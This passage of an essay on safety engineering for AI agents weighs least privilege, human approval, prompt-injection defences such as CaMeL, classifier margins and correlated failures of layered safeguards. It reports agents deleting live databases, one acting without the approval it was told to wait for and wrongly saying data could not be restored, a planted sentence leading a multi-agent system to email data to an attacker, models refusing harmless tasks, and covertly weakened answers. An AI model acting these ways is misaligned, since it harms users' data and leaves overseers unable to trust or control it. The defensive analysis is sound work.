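The most obvious gap was in least privilege, because the token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway offered narrower tokens, but the steps for creating one didn't make it obvious which to pick, and the easiest path gave more access than the work required. Deletions were also reversible only if made on Railway's website, which delayed them by 48 hours. The programming interface, which the agent used, carried them out at once. Railway has since extended the delay to the programming interface and to the deletion of backups, and says it will make each token's access level clearer.

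Crane initially reported that the backups were gone too. Railway says that they only appeared unavailable and that it recovered all the data, and Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. Railway has a commercial reason to present the problem as solved, but it had little to gain from admitting its own design faults, so its account of those is more credible.

The stored token and the cord at Goldsboro were both conveniences that let people act from a distance, and in both cases an unrelated problem triggered a dangerous step through them.

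Amazon's Kiro outage of December 2025 also involved excessive permissions, if the company's account is right. Amazon has since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review of access to production systems. The Stack notes that the company did not say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access for agents. A senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervention and that the result was "entirely foreseeable".

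Amazon argues that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same outage. The faulty role would have allowed that, but an agent may use a permission that a careful engineer would not. The evidence here is the weakest of the three because it consists of anonymous employees' accounts and a short, conflicting statement from Amazon, which sells the tool.

### A database agent in four versions

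Suppose a small retailer gives an agent access to its customer database to prepare reports and correct faulty records. The agent handles 1,000 tasks a day, and once in 10,000 tasks it issues a command that deletes the wrong data.

In the first version, the agent has full rights over the live database. The retailer can expect it to destroy live data about once every ten days.

In the second version, the agent works on a copy that the retailer refreshes every night, and its login doesn't open the live database. If the agent deletes something by mistake, the retailer now loses only the time it takes to make a new copy. Some of the agent's corrections still have to reach the live data. Suppose 2% of tasks end in a change that a separate program applies there. If those tasks go wrong as often as the rest and nobody checks them, the retailer will lose live data about once every 500 days. But reports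 from the copy may be a day out of date, and the retailer has a second set of personal data to protect. The copy also helps little if someone leaves a password for the live database on the agent's machine.

The third version adds delayed deletion. The live database hides deleted records for seven days before erasing them, and staff can restore any record they notice is missing in that time. If they notice nine deletions in ten, permanent losses fall to about one every 5,000 days, or nearly 14 years. The delay doesn't help if the agent enters wrong values, such as giving every customer the address of the next customer on the list, because no records have been deleted. To undo that, the retailer would have to keep earlier versions of each record.

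The fourth version adds a spending limit, because none of the other changes stops an agent that keeps repeating an expensive query. At $2 a query and one query every ten seconds, a 12-hour overnight loop costs $8,640. A limit of $50 a day stops it after 25 queries. The database provider should enforce the limit, since an agent stuck in a loop may not check its spending.

| Accident | Full rights | With a copy | With delayed deletion as well | With a spending limit as well |
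|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes live data that it took for test data | Data lost | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented |
| A correction to the live data deletes the wrong records | Data lost | Data lost | Recoverable for seven days | Recoverable for seven days |
| A correction puts wrong values into the live data | Data corrupted | Data corrupted | Data corrupted | Data corrupted |
| A loop runs overnight | $8,640 | $8,640 | $8,640 | $50 |
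| Staff act on a wrong report | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |

Access controls can't prevent the accident in the last row, because the agent only has to give a wrong answer and a person acts on it. The retailer would have to check important figures against another source.

### Human approval

The retailer could also ask an employee to approve every change to the live database, but two well-known tendencies weaken this safeguard. People tend to trust a machine's output more than the evidence warrants (automation bias), and after approving many requests, they may stop reading them closely (approval fatigue).

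Lemkin's experience with Replit illustrates automation bias. The agent told him he couldn't restore his database, and he relied on that answer before finding that he could. He later said he should have challenged it. Amazon says that in one of its retail outages in 2026, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. In both cases, a person was in a position to catch the error. These two anecdotes don't show how often people make this mistake.

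Approval fatigue is better supported, though the 97% approval rate among Claude Code users proves little by itself, because nearly all of those prompts may have been harmless. Stronger evidence comes from Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands, in which the testers' catch rate fell by more than two-thirds over a long session, as one would expect if they were tiring of the prompts. But even early in a session they missed about five dangerous commands in six, and fatigue can't explain most of those misses. Perhaps many testers didn't understand the commands.

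In the retailer's second version, an approver who caught wrong deletions at the testers' overall rate of 13.6% would increase the time between losses from 500 days to about 580. Delayed deletion increases it to 5,000 days.

Defenders of human approval reply that it works when requests are rare and informative, and there is some support for this. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, according to Hyrax, a software vendor that reviewed Anthropic's data. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully but approve individual prompts by reflex. That may be right, but people also reject plans because they prefer a different approach, so the 39% doesn't show that they would spot a dangerous plan.

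Making permission requests rare is the easier part. Anthropic reports that letting the agent work freely inside a sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. The retailer's agent sends about 20 changes a day to the live database. If it asked for permission only when a change would delete records or alter more than 100 of them, it might ask just once or twice a week.

Making requests informative takes more design work. The command that deleted PocketOS's data identified its target by a string of letters and digits, which would have given an approver little idea of what it would delete. A better request would show that the command will erase the live customer database, how many records it will delete, and whether anyone can undo the deletion. This information should come from the database, because the agent may be wrong about what it is deleting. The approver could then confirm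 by typing the database's name, which is harder to do by reflex than clicking a button. The software also has to block the command until it is approved, since Lemkin's agent went ahead without approval despite instructions to wait.

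## Design principles against attackers, and their conflicts with accident prevention

The fourth version of the retailer's database agent can survive most of its own mistakes. But a customer could type a sentence into the delivery notes on his order telling any AI system that reads it to email the customer list to an outside address. If the agent can send email and obeys, none of its safeguards helps. The copy it works on holds the same names and addresses as the live database, one query costs too little to reach the spending limit, and restoring records doesn't make leaked data private again.

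In 1975, many commercial computer systems had features that prevented mistakes but did not stop a determined user from reading everything stored on them. These features could make accidental breaches so rare that any breach was probably deliberate. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) warned in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that it would still be wrong to claim that these systems provided any security.

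### Principles from 1975

Saltzer and Schroeder's paper is best known for its design principles, which are meant to reduce flaws that ordinary use doesn't reveal.

Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object. Railway broke this principle when it delayed deletions made on its website but not those made through its programming interface. An agent found that gap by accident, but an attacker would have searched for it. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. If a user approves a script once and the agent may then run it forever, anyone who can edit the script can change what the agent runs without a new approval.

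Open design means that protection should depend on keeping a key or password secret, not on hiding how the safeguard works. A key is easier to guard, and outsiders can inspect the design without weakening it. An AI company can publish how its agent's permissions work and keep only the credentials secret. Classifiers fit this principle badly because they have no key. An attacker with a copy of the classifier could test millions of wordings on their own machine, where the developer wouldn't see the failed attempts. Developers therefore have a good reason to publish the method but keep the trained classifier secret, though patient attackers will still learn something about it from the requests it blocks.

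Separation of privilege requires two keys that different people or programs hold, as with a bank's safe-deposit box. No single accident, deception or breach of trust is then enough to open the lock, so the principle helps against both accidents and attackers. For example, an agent might prepare a transfer of model weights that goes ahead only after employees on two different teams approve it. If the agent can read a file containing both employees' passwords, it can give both approvals itself.

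Least common mechanism means that users should share as little machinery as possible, because information can pass between them through whatever they share. If an assistant keeps one memory for all its customers, an instruction planted in one customer's session can affect other customers' sessions. Separate memories prevent this, but the operator has to store some information many times.

Saltzer and Schroeder took two further ideas from physical security and cautioned that they apply only imperfectly to computers. One is the work factor, the effort needed to get around a safeguard. Someone who types a four-letter password every ten seconds needs 53 days to try all 456,976 possibilities, but a computer that tries a million a second needs less than half a second. For many safeguards this calculation is impossible, because the attacker gets through by finding a mistake in the design, and it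 is hard to predict how long that will take. The same is true of jailbreaks. A developer can measure how long its red team took to find one, but another team might try a different idea first and take more or less time.

Compromise recording means making sure that a breach leaves a trace. Saltzer and Schroeder's example is an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy file cabinet. A thief can get in, but only by damaging the cabinet. On computers, a clever attacker may be able to erase the trace, so an agent's logs should go to a machine that the agent can't change, and someone has to read them. A record is most useful when the owner can make the stolen thing worthless, for example by replacing a password, and the retailer can't do that with its customers' home addresses.

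### A lock on the bomb

The United States used separate devices to protect its nuclear weapons against accidents and against unauthorised use. *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control* (Elliott, 2005) covers both, since an unsanctioned detonation would be as devastating as an accidental one. Later weapons use a pulse pattern to guard against accidents, but a thief with the manual could reproduce it, so the weapon also needs a lock with a secret code, called a permissive action link (PAL).

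The original worry was more about allies than thieves. Around 1960, American inspectors visited NATO bases where aircraft stood ready to take off with American nuclear weapons on board and foreign pilots in the cockpit. At a German airfield, the only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if he tried to leave without permission, and Harold Agnew, a physicist from Los Alamos, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

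The first locks had three-digit combinations. A later type used four digits, which gives 10,000 codes, and a thief entering one every ten seconds would need 28 hours to try them all. More recent locks take six or twelve digits and disable the weapon after too many wrong entries. If the limit were five, a thief would have a 1 in 200,000 chance of guessing a six-digit code. Designers expected a skilled thief to bypass the lock instead of guessing the code, so they buried the lock deep inside the weapon and made the weapon unusable if someone tampered with it.

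PALs also made the weapons harder to use legitimately. The limit on wrong codes applies to a crew that keeps mistyping as well as to a thief who is guessing, so it could disable a weapon that its owners need. The American military resisted PALs for years. The navy did without them at sea, where outsiders had little chance of seizing a weapon and a submarine might not receive a code in time. It relied on procedures that involved several keys and most of the crew.

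According to a popular story, the US Air Force set the launch code for its missiles to eight zeros. Bellovin (2004) objects in *The secret code is 00000000* that the story confuses permissive action links (PALs) with "use control systems", which are separate devices that prevent a launch. If the story is true, it still shows why Saltzer and Schroeder included ease of use among their principles. People who think a lock may stop them from doing their job have a reason to defeat it themselves.

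### Separating untrusted text from the power to act

The retailer could train its agent to ignore instructions in delivery notes, or add a classifier to look for them. Both measures depend on a model recognising an attack, and attackers can keep rewording their instructions. The retailer could instead assume that some planted instructions will fool the model, and design the system so that they can't trigger anything harmful.

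CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this with two language models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain it with a request to send Julie a summary of some job applications:

1. A planning model reads the request but none of the applications. It writes a short program that fetches the applications, has them summarised and sends the summary to Julie.
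2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the applications and writes the summary.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from. Before each action, it can check the data against rules, such as one that forbids sending private data to outsiders.

If one application says "email all of this to Ruth", the quarantined model may copy that sentence into the summary. But the program has no step for emailing Ruth, and nobody who could add one has read the sentence. An applicant can still get the quarantined model to praise him in the summary, and may be able to influence a choice the program already contains, such as whether to invite a candidate to an interview.

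CaMeL is one of several published designs of this kind. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six, which all follow the same rule. Once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with serious consequences.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker's text can still do |
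|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing, if it arrives in the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading anything untrusted | Change the contents of an email that is already in the plan |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a simple answer, such as yes or no | Make that model misjudge its own document |
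| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text | Falsify the information it is asked for |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Falsify data that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The system turns a user's request into a database query, then removes the request before the model writes its answer | Affect the query |

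Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can be made reliably secure with current language models, so each of their design patterns limits what the agent can do. An action selector suits a customer service bot with a dozen standard replies, but it wouldn't work for writing software.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simpler check that a developer can make before building anything. In a single session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it reads untrusted text, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with outsiders. The retailer's agent has all three. To remove one, the retailer could keep the delivery notes out of what the agent reads, give it invented customers instead of real ones, or stop it from sending messages and making changes. If the job needs all three properties, Meta says that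 a person should approve the agent's actions or that another reliable method should check them.

The rule does little to prevent accidents, as Meta acknowledges. One of Meta's examples of an acceptable design is a coding agent that can change live systems but reads only trusted material. Replit's agent could have fit that description when it deleted Lemkin's database, since nobody had planted any instructions. The human approval that Meta uses as a fallback is also weak if approvers resemble the testers who stopped fewer than one in seven dangerous commands.

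Separation can also fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A coordinating agent asked a database agent for the job applications, had them summarised, and put the summary into its instructions to a third agent, which sent messages. The third agent's planning model treated everything in those instructions as coming from its user, so it followed the planted sentence, adding a step to its program that emailed the data to the attacker. The remedy is to pass instructions and data between agents through separate channels and have the software enforce the distinction.

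### What the separation costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues also measured how much work agents can still do under CaMeL. They tested five language models on 112 multi-step professional tasks in which a coordinating agent delegates to four specialists. CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across all five models, and by 13.4 points for the two most capable, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Separate channels for instructions and data lowered the rate by a further 3.2 points across all five models and by less than one point for those two.

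At least part of the loss occurs because the planning model has to write its program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can read a table to find that the dates are in the third column, whereas CaMeL's planner needs that information in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add descriptions of what each tool returns before CaMeL worked reasonably well. The loss seems smaller with better planners, so it may keep falling, although five models are too few to establish a trend.

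*SecureClaw* (2026), which introduces a rival defence, reports a less favourable result for CaMeL. CaMeL stopped every attack but completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, while the rival completed 59. The comparison used an adapted version of CaMeL, and the people who ran it had their own system to promote, so some of the gap may come from a poor fit. Together, the two sets of results suggest that how much usefulness is lost with CaMeL depends heavily on the model, the tasks and how carefully someone sets the system up.

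The computation required varies even more. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The protected agent processed 1.88 times as much text as an unprotected one. A version of another defence, FIDES, processed 29.6 times as much because it called the planner again at every step with the whole history.

Users also have to be more precise about what they want. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *AutoDojo* that attacks succeed far more often when the user names no action and tells the agent to do whatever a document says. Given a request such as "deal with my emails", a planner can settle little in advance.

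The separation can also make accidents more likely. An agent that is about to clear out a test folder might open a file, read "live customer data, do not delete" and stop. CaMeL's planner would never receive that warning, so unless the program already included a check for live data, it would delete the folder anyway. The same software that keeps an attacker's text from changing the plan also blocks a warning from an honest colleague. Delayed deletion would protect the data in this case, which is a good reason to keep the accident safeguards when adding the security ones.

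### Who is asking

In misuse, unlike in prompt injection, the user has bad intentions, and the model may have no way of knowing. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) illustrates this with phishing. The text of an email that tells an employee to open an attachment before an urgent deadline is ordinary. The attachment makes the email malicious, and the model never sees it. A model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would therefore have to refuse ordinary emails too.

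They conclude that a model judging single requests will block some innocent people and help some guilty ones, so most defences against misuse belong outside the model. For example, email scanners can check attachments, and analysts who look at an account's history can weigh hundreds of requests together and perhaps compare them with a real attack.

*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their essay, accepts many of its points but argues that some measures belong in the model. Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions, such as sexual images of children, where the content is harmful whatever anyone does with it. Their argument is also weaker when a request reveals most of the plan, as with a request for working ransomware, which few innocent people need. When they wrote, they judged that openly released models added little risk in cybersecurity, but newer models have made that judgement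 hard to sustain. Anthropic at first considered models in Fable 5's class too dangerous to release because they were so good at finding software flaws.

Tiered access supplies some of the missing context, because the developer finds out who the user is and sets the safeguards accordingly. Anthropic offers two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 is open to the public behind strict classifiers, while Claude Mythos 5 has looser safeguards and is restricted to selected organisations. OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra, whose public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. Axios reported in September 2026 that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI says it plans to widen access and offer less restrictive safeguards through its Daybreak programme.

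After Fable 5 returned from a suspension in June 2026, Anthropic explained how its classifiers sort cybersecurity requests.

| Class | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a system to test it, writing code that exploits a flaw | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
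| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but still block a large share |
| Benign | Fixing known flaws, reading logs, studying malware | Allow |

Anthropic's description of the high-risk class closely matches Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Anthropic distinguishes legitimate work from harmful work by who is doing it and with what authorisation. A professional tester and an attacker may send identical requests, so the classifier blocks both, and the tester has to get access some other way.

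The line between high and low risk also depends on what other companies' models can do. Anthropic blocks Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find. If those models can already find a flaw, an attacker gains nothing by using Fable 5 to find it, and Anthropic sees a benefit in letting defenders find and fix it.

The developer still needs to monitor the users it has vetted, because an approved account is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one, and the developer learns little about each employee by approving their organisation. Small security firms, and researchers in countries where the developer has few contacts, may also struggle to pass vetting even though they do legitimate work.

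### Doors that must open and doors that must stay shut

Buildings have had a version of this conflict for much longer. In 1911, a fire at the Triangle garment factory in New York killed 146 people. The owners had kept one of the exits locked, partly to stop workers from stealing, and the locked door trapped workers during the fire.

A fire exit has to let people out without letting intruders in. The usual solution is a door with no outside handle and a bar across the inside that anyone can push to open it. This works because the people escaping and the intruders come from opposite sides. It works less well in a shop, where the thief is also inside. Some shop exits stay locked for about 15 seconds while an alarm sounds, but they open at once if the fire alarm goes off, so a thief can avoid the delay by setting off the fire alarm.

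When a safeguard fails, AI operators have to choose between shutting the system down and running it without that safeguard. Suppose a hospital's AI assistant warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations, and the classifier that screens its inputs stops responding. Shutting the assistant down could hurt patients, and an attacker who can overload the classifier could cause a shutdown at any time. But if the assistant keeps running, the same attacker can use the overload to get past the classifier.

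After the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulators required reinforced cockpit doors that lock from the inside to keep hijackers out. But cabin crew may need to get in if the pilots fall ill or lose consciousness. In 2005 the pilots of a Helios Airways jet lost consciousness from lack of oxygen, and a flight attendant reached the controls too late to save the plane. On aircraft such as the Airbus A320, cabin crew can therefore enter an emergency code that unlocks the door after a short delay if nobody in the cockpit responds. Since a hijacker might force a flight attendant to reveal the code, a pilot can override it and keep the door locked for several minutes at a time.

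On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings flight 9525 left the cockpit, and his co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, locked him out. Lubitz then flew the A320 into the French Alps and killed all 150 people on board. The door worked as intended, but its designers had assumed that any attacker would be in the cabin.

A different setting on the lock would not have solved the problem, and French investigators did not recommend a different lock. Whether an honest pilot is shutting out a hijacker who has the code or a murderous pilot is shutting out his captain, someone outside is asking to come in and someone inside is refusing. Neither the code nor the switch shows which of them to trust. If the code always opened the door, hijackers would have a way in.

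Europe's aviation regulator recommended keeping two crew members in the cockpit at all times, a form of separation of privilege. It relaxed that advice in 2016. A second person can open the door for a locked-out captain but may not be able to overpower a pilot, and the practice gives more people access to the cockpit.

If any administrator can cancel an emergency stop for AI agents, a malicious one can keep a dangerous agent running. If nobody can, one false alarm may halt a service that people depend on. Requiring two administrators to cancel a stop is a reasonable compromise if two are always on duty.

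### What a refusal gives away

To prevent accidents, a system should tell users what went wrong. For example, if an agent explains that it stopped because a folder held live data, the user can correct the request. But such explanations also help attackers. A refusal that names the phrase that triggered it helps someone looking for a jailbreak, much as a lock that lit up whenever a digit was right would help a thief. Trying every code on a four-digit lock takes up to 10,000 attempts, but with that feedback the thief would need at most 40, or ten for each digit.

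Withholding the explanation for a refusal slows the attacker but doesn't stop him. Ma and colleagues automated an attack that rewrites planted instructions based only on whether each attempt worked. To withhold even that information, a developer would have to hide the refusal itself.

Anthropic tried this with Fable 5. The model passed risky requests about biology and cybersecurity to a less capable model and told the user. For some requests about building advanced AI systems, however, it gave a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic expected the hidden limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The policy was in the model's 319-page safety document, and researchers began protesting within hours of the release. Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limits visible.

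Quietly weakening answers made some sense for security, because an attacker who doesn't know he has failed has no reason to try something else. But it also meant that false positives could cause accidents. An honest engineer may build something on a quietly weakened answer, whereas a visible refusal would send him elsewhere for help. Because Anthropic had disclosed the practice, honest users also had reason to doubt good answers. A visible refusal with few details seems the better compromise for the public, and vetted users could get the full explanation.

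### The price of a wide margin

Anthropic also gave Fable 5 a wider "safety margin" than its earlier models. A classifier with a safety margin blocks requests that are probably but not clearly harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards would block some harmless requests. Goldman reports that Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had just joined the company, called them "a little too trigger-happy".

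The ratio of harmless to malicious requests that a classifier blocks depends mostly on the base rate, the share of all requests that are malicious. If one request in a million is malicious and the classifier blocks 0.1% of harmless requests, then out of a million requests it blocks about 1,000 harmless ones and at most one malicious one, so about 99.9% of the requests it blocks are harmless.

A wider margin blocks more harmless requests for each malicious one it catches. Suppose it raises the share of malicious requests caught from 95% to 99% and the false positive rate from 0.1% to 1%. In 100 million requests, 100 of them malicious, the classifier would catch four more malicious requests and block about 900,000 more harmless ones, or 225,000 for each extra catch. If a wrongly blocked request costs its user a dollar's worth of time, each extra catch costs $225,000. That would be absurdly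 expensive for stopping a phishing email, but it could be cheap for stopping decisive help with a weapon that might kill thousands.

Developers can block fewer harmless requests for each malicious one by applying the strict rule only where malicious requests are common. If one in 100 requests for code that exploits a software flaw is malicious, a classifier that blocks all of them stops 99 harmless requests for each malicious one. Tiered access reduces the harm from those 99 blocks, because the professionals who most need such code can apply for the less restricted model.

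Looking at whole accounts also helps. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, an honest user who sends 100 requests has about a 1 in 6,500 chance of setting off three or more alarms if the errors are independent. The errors are not independent for security researchers, because much of their normal work resembles an attack. A rule that suspends an account after three alarms would suspend them much more often than other honest users.

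Models can refuse too much even without a separate classifier. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' experiments, Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks from a well-known prompt-injection test. They suspect that it associated the test environment with attacks, so the figure may be a poor guide to everyday use. Without CaMeL, the model completed 69% of the tasks, so many of the refusals presumably came in other set-ups.

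In cybersecurity, false positives can help attackers. Anthropic classes installing security updates and responding to break-ins as benign, but accepts that the safety margin will sometimes block such work. A defender who can't get help with a flaw may take longer to fix it, which gives attackers more time to find and exploit it without Fable 5's help.

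## When layers of protection fail together

A developer can put several safeguards in a row instead of widening the margin on one classifier. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the approach AI developers now take. A diagram in the report shows the layers as slices of Swiss cheese, where a hole in one slice usually has solid cheese behind it.

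The argument for layers has four steps:

1. Every safeguard fails sometimes.
2. Harm occurs only if all of them fail on the same occasion.
3. Their failures are independent, so the failure of one layer doesn't make the failure of another any more likely.
4. The chance that all of them fail is therefore the product of their separate chances.

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten techniques that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together one time in 10 billion. If the techniques always fail on the same occasions, they all fail one time in ten, so nine of them add no protection.

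Hardly anyone disputes the first step. The second is false when some route bypasses a layer, as Railway's programming interface bypassed the 48-hour delay on deletions. The third is the weakest, because a single event can defeat several layers. At Goldsboro, a bomb's fall from a disintegrating aircraft defeated several of its safety devices in succession.

### The beta-factor model

Since the 1970s, nuclear engineers have often used the beta-factor model to calculate the effect of partly dependent failures. In this model, a layer can fail alone or from a common cause that disables every layer at once. Beta (β) is the share of each layer's failures that come from the common cause.

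If each layer fails with probability p, the common cause occurs with probability βp, and each layer fails alone with probability (1 − β)p. All n layers fail if the common cause occurs or if each of them happens to fail alone:

P(all fail) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]ⁿ

The result is slightly too high because it double-counts cases where both happen. With three layers, p = 1/100 and β = 1/10, the first term is 0.001 and the second is about 0.0000007. All three layers therefore fail together about once in 1,000 cases, compared with once in a million if their failures were independent.

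| Layers, each failing once in 100 cases | Independent | 1% of failures shared | 10% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 5,000 | about 1 in 930 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 9,900 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | about 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |

If the layers share 10% of their failures, a third layer reduces the risk only a little and a fourth hardly at all. Halving that share, β, would nearly halve the risk, so a developer who already has three layers should usually reduce what those layers have in common before adding another.

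Engineers often assume a β between 1% and 10% for similar pieces of industrial hardware. AI developers have no comparable failure records, so the 10% here is only an illustration. The model is also crude, because a real common cause may disable two layers and leave the third working.

### Twenty-seven programs

In the 1980s some engineers hoped to make software reliable by having separate teams write the same program, running all the versions at once and taking the majority answer. They called this N-version programming. Someone suggested that voting would make it safe to buy the versions by mail order from hobbyists. The Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much.

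John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption behind this in an experiment with 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. They reported the results in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Each student wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other.

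Knight and Leveson accepted a program only after it had passed 200 random tests. They used a different set for each program, because a shared set might have removed the same faults from all of them. They then ran the 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, when independent failures would have produced about 127. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. One of the Virginia programs failed in 323 cases, and one of the Irvine programs failed in all of them. If the two had failed independently, the expected overlap would have been less than one case.

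About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. More than one student tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

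Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about it. The original paper covered one small problem and rejected the assumption of independence, but it did not claim that extra versions are useless.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains how programs written separately can fail together. Some inputs are harder to handle than others, and most programmers find the same ones hard.

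Let θ(x) be the proportion of all the programs people might write that would fail on input x. A program picked at random fails with a probability equal to the average of θ over all inputs, which is written E[θ]. Two programs picked separately both fail on input x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The term (E[θ])² is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. Var(θ), the variance of θ, measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, and it is positive unless every input is equally hard. The programs therefore fail together more often than independence predicts, even though their programmers did not communicate.

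The same calculation applies to safeguards. Suppose three classifiers each miss 1% of harmful requests. They catch all of the easy requests, which make up 98% of the total, but each independently has a 50% chance of missing any of the hard ones. All three miss a hard request one time in eight, so they all miss one harmful request in 400 overall. Multiplying the three 1% miss rates would give one in a million. The classifiers fail together more often than that because the same requests are hard for all of them, even though no shared component broke and no classifier copied another's mistake.

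Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies across inputs, so they chose a distribution that seemed reasonable. Their hypothetical programs failed once in 5,000 cases on average, and no more than 10% of them failed even on the hardest inputs. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote among five versions would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but with varying difficulty it took seventeen versions.

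They also found that adding versions can make a vote less accurate if more than half of the programs fail on some inputs, because the wrong answer is then more likely to win. Layered safeguards avoid this problem when any one layer can block a request, but false positives then accumulate because each layer can also block harmless requests.

### Mistakes that language models share

AI safeguards have more reasons to fail together than the 27 programs did. A classifier may start from the same base model as the chatbot it protects. Even if it doesn't, both have probably learned from much of the same web text, and the developer may have trained both using the same list of prohibited content. A harmful request that the list doesn't cover could then get past the chatbot's refusal training, the input classifier and the output classifier.

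AI coding agents repeat each other's mistakes. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to agents built on 23 models, and each wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many had the same geometric error. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. The error appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agent systems.

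A larger study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected from random choice. Among 349 models on another, it happened 42% of the time, compared with about 13% expected from random choice.

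Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Buying a classifier from a second supplier may therefore provide less diversity than a buyer might expect.

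Layered safeguards fail together whenever they miss the same request, whatever their reasons, so agreement on a wrong answer doesn't fully capture the risk. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) used a measure that also counts how often models are wrong on the same questions, after allowing for their accuracy. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more capable models made more similar mistakes.

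They also had nine models judge other models' answers without an answer key. Every judge favoured models that resembled it, even after allowing for accuracy. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers right and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). A judge tends to accept mistakes it would have made itself, which is worrying whenever one AI model checks another's work.

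*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models in its sample got wrong. Even if each model had gotten 70% of the questions wrong, the expected number would have been well below one if their failures were independent. Some of the 160 may have had wrong answers in the answer key, but probably not enough to explain the gap.

Newer models still tend to fail together. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) found that models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, which may help safeguards that need only one layer to flag a problem, but all 15 failed on the rest, about one question in 60. If each had failed independently on half of the questions,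 all 15 would have failed together on only about one in 33,000.

These studies all examined exam questions and short programs. They make it likely that AI classifiers miss many of the same harmful requests, but they don't show what β a developer should assume for a particular pair.

### Training methods with the same weaknesses

Dung and Mai looked for common weaknesses in alignment techniques. They compared seven techniques against seven conditions that might make a technique fail.

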